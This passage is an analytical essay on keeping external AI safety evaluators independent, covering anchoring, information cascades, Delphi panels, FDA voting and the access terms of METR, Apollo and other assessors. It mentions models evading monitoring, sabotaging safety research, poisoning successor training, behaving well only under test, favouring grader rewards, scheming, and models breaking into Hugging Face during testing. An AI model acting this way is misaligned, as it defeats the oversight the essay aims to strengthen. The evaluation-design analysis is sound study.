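where diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, makes this point, and reports that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed it.

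Suppose the true risk is 18 per cent and three evaluators first estimate it at 2, 8 and 20 per cent. After seeing each other's estimates, they move to 8, 10 and 12 per cent.

| | Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 2, 8, 20 | 120 | 56 | 64 |
| After the exchange | 8, 10, 12 | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |

The exchange nearly halves the typical error, which helps a regulator who planned to rely on one evaluator chosen at random. A regulator who planned to average all three estimates gains nothing. She now sees three experts who agree to within 4 points, and she no longer has the one estimate that was nearly right.

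### Why the experiments disagree

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more hopeful result by varying whose answers people could see. They randomly assigned people to an equal network, in which everyone saw the same number of other people's answers, to a centralised network, in which everyone saw the answer of one person at the hub, or to a control group with no contact. The average answer became more accurate in the equal networks. In the centralised networks, it was as likely to get worse as better, because it moved towards the answer of the person at the hub.

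The equal networks improved because people with better first answers revised less. Suppose the truth is 10, one person answers 12 and another answers 30. If the first moves a tenth of the way to the other's answer and the second moves halfway, they end up at 13.8 and 21, and their average falls from 21 to 17.4. If the first instead moves halfway and the second a tenth, the average rises to 24.6. So exchanging numbers helps when the more accurate people revise less, but the exchange can't guarantee that they will.

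The more accurate members of a group often don't stick to their estimates after seeing other people's. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Exchanging numbers made the average more accurate in 45 of 100 groups, no better than chance. Groups improved when the more accurate members stuck to their estimates and got worse when they didn't.

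In the same experiment, another 100 groups discussed the question in a chatroom. Discussion helped 69 per cent of the time when most members' first answers were on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and 40 per cent of the time when most were on the opposite side. The most talkative person had a lot of influence but was hardly more likely to be accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about the discussion step in IDEA, although strangers chatting for three minutes are not much like evaluators going through test results with a facilitator.

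The effect of social influence also depends on how the first answers are distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Equal influence worked best when the first answers were spread fairly evenly around their average. When a few people had made enormous overestimates, giving one person more influence tended to help, because it reduced the weight of those guesses. The Zurich questions drew many such overestimates, so Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error on a logarithmic scale. However, they showed some students the ordinary group average, which the largest guesses had inflated.

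Estimates of catastrophic risk can also differ by factors of a hundred, so they may well have the same lopsided distribution. It is therefore hard to predict from these experiments whether an exchange would improve a safety panel's average. The finding about hubs is more useful, because evaluators who read one developer's conclusions and none of each other's form a centralised network with the developer at the hub. In a Delphi process, the developer becomes one participant among several.

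### Anchoring on your own first answer

A private first estimate can itself become an anchor. An evaluator who has written down 20 per cent might defend that figure against good evidence because it is hers. People anchor on numbers they worked out themselves, as the students who multiplied 8 × 7 × 6 did.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, looked for this effect in 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science. Each reviewed a fake paper about software that flags untrustworthy products online. The main result was in an animated chart. Half the reviewers saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the software improved on the baseline by less than 2 per cent. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and had them reload the page. The chart then played to the end, showing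 an improvement of more than 33 per cent, and the reviewers could change their scores. The other half saw the working chart from the start.

| Average score | Frozen chart | Same reviewers after the fix | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

If reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their final scores should have been lower than those of reviewers who saw the working chart from the start. Their final scores for the quality of the evidence were just as high. They closed three-quarters of the gap in the overall score, and the remaining difference was well within what chance would produce.

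However, the result for the overall score is weak evidence. Reviewers' scores varied so much that a trial of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were about 0.7 points. The frozen chart lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points, so the trial could easily have missed anchoring even if nobody had revised. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants. The score for evidence is more informative, because the frozen chart had a clear effect on it and that effect disappeared.

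The reviewers also had little reason to defend themselves. They had spent half an hour on the paper, no colleague was watching, and a computer had caused their mistake. An evaluator who has publicly estimated 20 per cent will find it much harder to lower the estimate to 5 per cent the following week. Keeping the first estimates sealed until the review is over would mostly avoid that problem.

Any self-anchoring that remains does less damage than anchoring on the developer's answer, which pushes all the evaluators' errors in the same direction. When evaluators stick to their own first answers, their errors differ, and averaging can cancel some of them.

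### Four estimates of one threat

Suppose a developer and three evaluators, Asha, Ben and Carla, have to estimate the probability that within six months an AI agent inside the company will evade the monitoring system and keep running unnoticed for at least a day. Each studies the technical evidence and sends a facilitator a probability with reasons before hearing from the others. They then exchange estimates and reasons, and all four settle on 7 per cent.

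A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which of these first rounds produced it.

| First round | Developer | Asha | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed from the start | 6% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| The developer stood alone | 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Carla stood alone | 2% | 3% | 3% | 20% | 7% |

If they agreed from the start, 7 per cent is a solid estimate and the first round adds little. If the developer first said 1 per cent and the other three separately said 9, a regulator might prefer the 9 to the consensus, and would want to know how the developer arrived at its other estimates.

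How to interpret the case where Carla stood alone depends on the reasons behind the estimates. Suppose the developer wrote that its monitoring system checks every agent, and Asha and Ben gave the same reason for their 3 per cent. The three low estimates, including the developer's, then rest on one claim, so Asha and Ben add little confirmation. Carla wrote 20 per cent because in her tests an agent ran for several minutes before the monitoring started.

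If Carla has found a real gap, the others should raise their estimates to about 20. If she tested an old version that the developer has since fixed, she should lower hers to about 3. An estimate of 7 makes sense only for someone who thinks there is about a 24 per cent chance that she is right, since $3+0.24\times17\approx7$. That could be a reasonable view to hold briefly, but somebody should rerun the test. A regulator who sees only the consensus figure would not learn that such a test exists.

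The first round also lets readers see that Carla moved from 20 to 7, three-quarters of the way to the others' average. If she explains in her second-round note that the developer showed her the fix and she confirmed it on two machines, she has probably learned something, although a reader might wonder why she stopped at 7. If she writes only that her colleagues seemed confident, a reader has good reason to go back to her first estimate of 20.

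Publishing all four first estimates also prevents arguments about how to combine them. The ordinary average in Carla's case is 7 per cent, but the median is 3 and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to large values, is 4.4. A developer that chose the method afterwards could more than halve the headline risk without changing anyone's estimate.

A panel of four is smaller than the five to 20 experts Rowe and Wright recommend, although one of the studies they cite found no significant difference in accuracy between groups of three, seven and 11. Anonymity is a bigger problem, because with four participants anyone could guess which answer came from the company. The facilitator can leave names off the reasons during the exchange and rewrite details that identify the author. Afterwards, the published record should identify the developer's estimate so that readers can compare it with the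 others.

The panel also shouldn't keep going until everyone agrees. Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds of numerical questions are usually enough, and that more rounds are a mistake if people have solid reasons for their different answers. If Carla still estimates 20 per cent after the developer has replied and she has repeated her test, the review should report her estimate and the three near 3 per cent, with the reasons for each.

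## The order of judgement and information cascades

Outside reviews of an AI model usually appear one after another, so an evaluator may read several verdicts before giving her own. This can waste much of what the evaluators know, even if none of them is biased. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that people who sensibly learn from earlier decisions can end up copying them instead of using their own information, which leaves the group worse off. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) reached a similar conclusion with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

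In an information cascade, each judge follows the earlier verdicts, so new verdicts stop reflecting the judges' private evidence. This can happen without anchoring, because every judge in Bikhchandani's model weighs the earlier verdicts correctly. Training evaluators to resist bias would therefore not prevent cascades.

### Why the third judge ignores her own evidence

Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Several judges study it privately, and each finds evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. They then announce "safe" or "dangerous" in turn. Each judge hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

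The first judge gives the verdict her evidence supports, so everyone can infer what she found. The second judge repeats that verdict if his own evidence agrees with it. If his evidence disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose both have said "safe" and the third judge has evidence of danger. If the model is safe, the chance of hearing two "safe" verdicts is $0.7\times(0.7+0.3\times0.5)=0.595$. If it is dangerous, the chance is $0.3\times(0.3+0.7\times0.5)=0.195$. Including her own evidence, the probability that the model is safe is

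$$\frac{0.595\times0.3}{0.595\times0.3+0.195\times0.7}\approx0.57.$$

The third judge should therefore say "safe", even though her own evidence suggests the model is unsafe. Since she would say "safe" either way, the fourth judge learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. A reader who hears a hundred "safe" verdicts in a row has learned only what the first two judges revealed, and should be 75 per cent confident that the model is safe.

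Cascades start quickly. There is a 79 per cent chance that one has begun after two judges, and only about 1 chance in 2,400 that none has begun after ten. If judges' evidence is right with probability $p$, a long line settles on the right answer with probability

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)},$$

which is 75 per cent when $p=0.7$.

| How the judges work | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One judge alone | 70% |
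| A long line, tossing a coin when torn | 75% |
| Majority of 3 private judgements | 78% |
| A long line, following their own evidence when torn | 84% |
| Majority of 5 private judgements | 84% |
| Majority of 11 private judgements | 92% |

When each judge's own evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, a thousand judges who give verdicts in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, do worse than three who judge privately. Much of the lost accuracy comes from torn judges tossing a coin, because later judges can't always tell whether the second verdict reflects evidence or the toss. If torn judges follow their own evidence instead, the line settles on the right answer $0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2)$, or 84 per cent, of the time. This would be a sensible rule for evaluators, since a torn judge thinks both answers equally likely and is no less likely to be right if she follows it. But verdicts given after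 a cascade begins still add no information, so adding judges to the line doesn't keep improving its accuracy as it would for a group of private judges.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with two urns. One contained two light balls and one dark ball, and the other two dark balls and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random and showed each participant one ball from it in private, putting the ball back each time. Participants then took turns guessing which urn it was, and were paid for a correct guess. They heard the earlier guesses but did not know which colours the others had seen.

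In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses were lopsided enough for a cascade to form, and one did in 41 of them. In the other rounds, participants who guessed according to their own ball gave later players new information, even if doing so lowered their own chance of winning. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and also found substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. Evaluators could face a similar incentive if they expect awkward questions only when they disagree with the developer.

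The urn experiments show that people can fall into cascades, but they don't measure how often safety evaluators do. Participants knew exactly how good everyone's evidence was, because each had seen one ball, but an evaluator who reads a "low risk" verdict may not know whether the developer tested for an afternoon or for three months.

### What breaks a cascade

Cascades depend on judges seeing each other's verdicts but not each other's evidence. If the third judge published her evidence of danger, she might still say "safe", but the fourth judge could take that evidence into account. Enough further evidence of danger would change the group's verdict.

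Even weak public evidence can break a cascade. Suppose two judges have said "safe", and somebody publishes a test that points to danger and is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the next judge's private evidence also points to danger, the test lowers their estimate of the chance that the model is safe from 57 to 47 per cent, and they say "dangerous". The test would work just as well after a hundred "safe" verdicts, because the last 98 added no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that a line of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time ends in the right cascade 81 per cent of the time without public evidence. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public release along the line, and to 98 per cent with an average of ten.

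However, publishing noisy evidence before anyone has judged can make things worse, because it may change the first person's decision and make it less informative to the next person. Bikhchandani and colleagues worried that sketchy health news, such as early reports about oat bran, could do more harm than good by starting a fad. A leaked test score could similarly start a cascade in a safety review.

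A better-informed judge can also break a cascade. After two "safe" verdicts, a judge should trust her own evidence over those verdicts if it is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Later judges can learn from her dissent if they know how good her evidence is.

Having judges give percentages also helps. The third judge would say 57 per cent safe if she had evidence of danger and 88 per cent if she had evidence of safety, so the next judge could tell which she had. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by In Ho Lee that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. METR's ratings in words are closer to yes-or-no verdicts, so the next evaluator learns less from them.

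### When the developer speaks first

The developer usually knows the model best and reaches its verdict before anyone else. In the cascade model, this is the worst order. Suppose the developer's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time and each evaluator's is right 70 per cent of the time. If the developer says "safe", an evaluator who finds evidence of danger still puts the chance of safety at 63 per cent, so she agrees, and so does every evaluator after her. Their unanimous verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than the developer's alone. If the developer and four evaluators had judged privately, their majority would have been right 86 per cent of the time.

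The developer needs to be only slightly better informed than the evaluators to have this effect. If it were slightly worse informed, the first evaluator would use her own evidence and everyone after her would benefit. Evaluators can sometimes get the same result by discounting the developer's verdict. If they think a company that wants to release its model is right only 65 per cent of the time when it says "safe", the first evaluator will report danger if her evidence points to it. But if she agrees with the developer, the next evaluator will agree with them both, even if her own evidence points to danger.

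In 2025, METR was somewhat like a judge late in the line, because it had Anthropic's conclusion, a draft of an internal Anthropic review and permission to talk to Apollo Research before it wrote its own verdict. But METR could also read much of the reasoning, ask follow-up questions and publish its objections, which all make a cascade less likely. The risk is greater for the next evaluator, who may learn that METR agreed without being able to check why when Anthropic redacts the most informative evidence from METR's review. Nobody has tested whether AI evaluators form cascades.

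Evaluators may also agree with the prevailing view to protect their reputations. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models experts who care only about seeming well informed. Suppose everyone already thinks an AI model is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time finds evidence of danger. She still thinks the model is probably safe, so reporting danger would probably make her look wrong. She therefore reports that it is safe, as would an expert who cared only about accuracy.

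In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model, the truth eventually becomes known and people judge each expert against it. That will rarely happen with small risks of catastrophe, so people may judge evaluators by comparing them with each other. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that such comparisons can also push experts to disagree, because an expert who wants to overtake her rivals has a reason to gamble on a different conclusion.

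### Letting junior judges speak first

Some courts have tried to solve the problem by changing who speaks first. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, describes ancient Jewish courts in which 23 judges heard a capital case. The court asked the eldest judge first in non-capital cases, but began with those "sitting at the side" in capital cases (Danby, 1919, *Tractate Sanhedrin*). A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.4.7* explains that the most respected judge spoke last so that his authority would not influence the junior ones.

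Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36* describes a ruling that a teacher and his student counted as one vote in capital cases because the teacher influenced the student's opinion. The Talmud later qualified the ruling, but its reasoning matches the formula for dependent assessors, in which an evaluator who copies the developer adds nothing.

The court also let judges in a capital case change their verdict from conviction to acquittal, but not the reverse, because it feared wrongful convictions most. In a safety review, wrongly concluding that a system is safe is usually the worse mistake, so an equivalent rule would let evaluators move freely towards "dangerous" but require new evidence from anyone moving towards "safe".

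Under the US Articles of War of 1806, voting in a court martial also began with the most junior officer. American courts martial now use secret written ballots. US Supreme Court justices used to vote in ascending order of seniority too, partly to protect new members from pressure. But they had already given their views in *descending* order, so the newest justice had heard every colleague's opinion before voting. Having junior members vote first can't do much if they already know what the senior members think.

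Even when junior judges do speak first, the order can backfire. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with four experts whose evidence is right 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 per cent of the time. We can call them Ana, Bo, Cy and Dee, and suppose they are judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Ana, Bo and Cy have evidence of danger, while Dee, the best informed, has evidence of safety. The table shows how the probability of danger changes for someone who hears only their verdicts.

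| Order | After one verdict | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Bo, Cy, Dee | 62.5% | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Ana, Bo, Dee, Cy | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

When the least expert goes first, Ana and Bo agree that the model is dangerous, and Cy says the same. He would have said so even if his evidence had pointed to safety, so the others learn nothing about his evidence from his verdict. Dee's evidence then outweighs Ana's and Bo's, and the group decides that the model is probably safe, even though all four pieces of evidence together give a 62.5 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Moving Cy to the end fixes this, because Cy's evidence can change the answer after Dee's verdict, and everyone knows he is using it.

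Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest skipping anyone who might have to go along with earlier speakers and letting that person speak at the end. This often helps, but with five experts of nearly equal skill, no speaking order always works. Once two experts agree, the next person's evidence is too weak to outweigh theirs, even though all three remaining experts may have evidence for the opposite view. Improving one member's evidence can also make the committee's decisions worse, because her stronger opinion may keep others from voicing their own.

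A small panel may lose only a little accuracy by judging in sequence. Five evaluators who are each right 70 per cent of the time, and who follow their own evidence when undecided, reach the right answer 82 per cent of the time if they judge in sequence and 84 per cent if they judge privately. A bigger practical problem is that choosing the best order requires knowing how accurate each evaluator is. Nobody knows whether METR or Apollo Research is more often right about catastrophic risk, and the answer probably depends on the question.

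### Submitting verdicts at the same time

If everyone submits a verdict at the same time, nobody has to choose an order. The FDA, the US drug regulator, adopted simultaneous voting in August 2007 for the committees of outside experts that advise it on difficult drugs and devices. Members had previously voted and explained their votes one by one. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) cites Banerjee's paper and warns that earlier votes may influence later ones, perhaps subconsciously.

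Under the newer procedure, members first discuss the evidence and settle what the question means. They then all vote at once. Shortly afterwards, each member's name and vote become public, and members can explain their votes. The FDA rejected secret ballots so that the public would know which expert holds which opinion. AI evaluators could similarly submit sealed verdicts and be named later.

Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from before and after the change. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 45 to 26 per cent. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, so Chan and Markou also checked what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved.

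| Outcome after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued for safety or efficacy reasons | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Later given a boxed warning, if approved without one | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |

A boxed warning is a prominent notice of severe risks on a drug's package insert. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after the change, so they had not simply become stricter. But the later drugs had spent less time on the market, so problems had less time to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, the fall in boxed warnings remained clear, but the fall in withdrawals could have been chance. All the committees switched at once, so none kept the old system for comparison. The results are encouraging, but other changes at the FDA could explain part of them.

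The FDA had worried mainly about members copying earlier votes. Chan and Markou estimate that more than half of the fall in unanimity came instead from broader discussion before the vote. They measured breadth by how widely the words in each transcript varied in meaning, a crude measure of what people learned. Members also spoke for more equal amounts of time and directed more of their questions to each other, which is consistent with this explanation. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan explains that people who expect to hear everyone's reasons during the vote have less incentive to ask for them beforehand. Similarly, an evaluator who expects to read METR's verdict before her own deadline may ask the developer fewer hard questions.

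Having evaluators submit their judgements at the same time stops them from influencing each other, but the developer's verdict can still influence them if they have already read it. If that verdict leads them all to start from an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe, an evaluator whose evidence is right 70 per cent of the time will answer "safe" whatever she finds. To prevent this, the developer's verdict has to be withheld until the evaluators have submitted their own.

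If that is impossible, an open discussion can sometimes do better than sealed votes. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest letting a few people speak openly until opinion is close to evenly balanced, then asking everyone else to report at the same time. In the 80 per cent example, an evaluator whose evidence was right 85 per cent of the time could say "dangerous" and lower the chance of safety to about 41 per cent, so the others' evidence would matter again. An expert known to lean against the prevailing view can also keep a debate going, because she is willing to report evidence that others would suppress. But if she would say "dangerous" whatever she found, nobody learns anything from her report.

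### Publishing evidence before verdicts

Evaluators could also share their test results and transcripts before anyone announces a verdict. Suppose five evaluators each have one piece of evidence that points to the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. If they publish all five pieces, each can reach the right verdict 84 per cent of the time. Everyone may then give the same verdict, but all the evidence is still available, and a sixth evaluator can add hers.

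Readers should count those five verdicts as one judgement based on five pieces of evidence. They can learn whether the evaluators interpret evidence differently only if each evaluator records a private estimate before the exchange, as in the Delphi method. Sharing evidence first would make those estimates better informed but less independent.

OpenAI's assessors will face a similar choice. Transluce's project on OpenAI's alignment tests should take six weeks, and Apollo Research's work inside the company four months. They are asking different questions, but both cover deceptive behaviour. If Transluce publishes a reassuring verdict first, Apollo's staff could read it before reaching their own. Transluce could instead publish its evidence on deception as soon as it is ready, and both could withhold their overall verdicts until Apollo has finished.

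The drawback of waiting is that OpenAI could release another model in those four months. An evaluator who finds a serious danger should report it immediately, even if that influences everyone else. Evaluators can hold back a reassuring verdict for longer, and in the cascade model, an early "safe" verdict from a trusted evaluator stops a later evaluator from reporting danger.

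## What evaluators lose by working blind, and how disclosure can be staged

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out that some of the most dangerous behaviour can therefore appear before a model's release. An outside evaluator who receives the finished model a week before launch would be too late to see it. Hiding the developer's verdict from her wouldn't solve this problem, and hiding the developer's records as well would make it worse.

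### What a finished model doesn't show

In September Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also described three general limits of such tests. A dangerous model may cause harm inside the company long before release, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect by testing the model. And some models can recognise a test, so a deceptive one could behave well for the evaluator and differently afterwards. To address the last problem, Apollo Research (2026) recommends "white-box" access, which lets evaluators study a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

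Evaluators also learn from watching a model change during training. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what users ask for. To see a trend like that, an evaluator needs several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it hides its behaviour competently and its reasoning is unreadable. Early in training, one of these conditions may not hold. To take an invented example, if tests caught a schemer 20 per cent of the time in the finished model and 60 per cent of the time at an earlier checkpoint, running both tests would catch it 68 per cent of the time, provided they failed independently. Apollo says its case depends on scheming being much easier to detect during training. If a model hides its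 scheming well throughout, neither test will work.

Access can also make an evaluator more worried. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, gives an example from METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. The private version of the report included real cases of worrying model behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that two ways for a model to sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than they appeared in the public version. They also recommended that Anthropic add AI systems that undermine the company's own safety decisions to its list of dangers.

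A reviewer who refused to read the private report would have missed all of this. She would also have avoided seeing Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but Anthropic could have given her the cases without the conclusion.

The developer's help also saves evaluators time. Axios reported that the pace of development and soaring computing costs are putting evaluators under pressure. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre as evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous testing. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's February report, it received 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Without such help, an evaluator with ten working days might spend four of them finding out which tools a model needs, which the developer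 could have explained in an email.

### Facts an evaluator needs and conclusions she doesn't

For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. METR asked, for example, whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform during training, and whether it might do complex reasoning that never appeared in its written text. METR also asked whether its own access was good enough to match the best performance anyone inside the company had seen. An outsider could test a finished model for months without settling some of these questions.

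But an answer to a factual question can contain a conclusion. Anthropic, for example, called the training pressure on its model's written reasoning "negligible", a judgement it later revised. If evaluators first ask what the training rewarded and penalised, and how often, they can decide for themselves whether the pressure matters.

| The evaluator needs | She can wait for |
|---|---|
| What the training rewarded and penalised | Whether this could have taught the model to hide its reasoning |
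| The tools, prompts and computing budget that bring out the model's best work | Whether the model is below a danger threshold |
| Which agents the monitoring covers, and its logs | Whether the monitoring is good enough |
| Transcripts of incidents | The developer's explanation of them |
| Every answer to a staff survey | The developer's summary of the survey |

An evaluator needs to know the developer's best test score, because a much lower score of her own probably means she has set the model up badly. But a low score from the developer also suggests that the model is safe, so seeing it first could bias her. She could run her own tests before seeing the developer's score, then try again if hers was far below it. Publishing both attempts would show how much the developer's help had mattered.

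### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed

In its October 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to "close the gap" between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The rest of METR's staff are kept separate from the work these six do.

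春夏冬 lists the kinds of information Anthropic excludes, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models. Anthropic says that architecture details carry a high risk if they leak and are usually of little relevance to safety. But METR's 2025 question about hidden reasoning was partly about architecture, because a model's design affects how much it can work out between one written word and the next. Anthropic says it will share such details, with explicit internal approval, when they are highly relevant.

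Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see for a narrow investigation and must approve what they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage contains information that must be removed, but METR can say publicly what access it had.

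OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Models, checkpoints, training data, test results and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
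| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | A place for its researchers inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the assessors publish, but it also lets the company redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will write two reports, and that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

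Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a rule that evaluators must record their own judgement before reading the company's. OpenAI's protocols cover scope, security, disputes, staff discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo will work in two stages, but these divide up the four claims it is checking and don't require it to reach its own judgement before seeing OpenAI's. METR's team at Anthropic will probably hear the company's opinions on its first day, because Anthropic staff are supposed to treat the team as colleagues.

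The new agreements allow a better order, in which evaluators read transcripts before they see OpenAI's own findings. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It could search a sample of transcripts before opening OpenAI's monitoring records, then compare its list of problems with the ones OpenAI had flagged. Transluce could also read the transcripts before the safety case documents, because its published terms don't require it to read them together.

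Critics of OpenAI's programme have mostly complained that evaluators get too little access. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says it isn't getting that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

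These restrictions are poorly suited to keeping evaluators independent. Evaluators will hear less of what OpenAI's staff think, but the approved employees are likely to know and share the official view, while someone who contacts an evaluator unprompted may know about a problem that the official view leaves out. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

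### Judging first and reading the verdict second

An evaluator can have deep access and still reach her own judgement if she receives the developer's material in stages. The procedure below adapts methods from other fields, especially sequential unmasking in forensic science and the private first round of a Delphi exercise. It is a proposal, and no AI developer or evaluator has announced using all of it.

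1. The evaluator writes down the dangers she thinks matter, the tests she would run for each and the results that would alarm her.
2. The developer gives her the model, the technical facts and the raw evidence. She can add dangers and tests as she learns more, with a date on each addition.
3. She records a dated judgement, with a probability, a range and her reasons.
4. She opens the developer's conclusions.
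5. She discusses them with the developer and logs every change to her judgement, with the reason for it.
6. She publishes her first judgement, her final one and the log.

In the first step, the evaluator should give her plan to a third party for safekeeping, not to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Position* (2025) that evaluators need privacy too, because a test is much less useful once the developer has seen it. The developer could then train its model on the questions, even by accident.

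The developer should also deposit its conclusions with the third party before the third step. Otherwise it could learn that the evaluator was worried about monitoring and rewrite its chapter on monitoring before she read it. Someone outside the review team would also have to remove conclusions from the technical material, because a file name like "harmless incidents" reveals what the developer concluded.

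Suppose an evaluator is estimating the chance that an AI agent will sabotage safety research over the next six months. She records 15 per cent in the third step. She then opens the developer's report, which puts the chance at 3 per cent, and after a week of discussion she settles on 5 per cent. Her log might look like this:

| Change | Reason in the log | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% to 9% | A second monitor checks agents' code before it runs | She tried it on the company's system |
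| 9% to 7% | One of her tests gave the model more access than real agents have | The developer's explanation |
| 7% to 5% | The developer knows its systems better | Nothing specific |

Her judgement has moved 10 of the 12 points towards the developer's, for an anchoring index of 0.83. The index is high partly because she lowered her estimate after testing the second monitor, as any good evaluator would have. Her final change may also be reasonable, but a regulator who uses her final estimate and also reads the developer's report would be counting the developer's opinion twice. The log lets the regulator use 9 per cent or 7 per cent, depending on how much of the developer's explanation they accept.

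In its paired reviews in spring 2026, METR already did something like the last two steps and included an appendix on the differences each time. To follow the full procedure, it would also need to publish a judgement from the third step. In a ten-day review, even one page on the most important risk would be useful.

The procedure takes longer because the evaluator has to write a list of dangers and read raw evidence without the developer's explanation. Her list may also include silly dangers, since she writes it before she understands the system. If she is short of time, she could use the stages only for questions that require a lot of interpretation, and read everything at once for clearer ones, such as whether an attack gets past a safeguard.

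### The interview METR managed to get

METR tried something similar in 2025, except that it read Anthropic's responses to the checklist first, then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It wanted to find out whether the company had misrepresented anything. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews.

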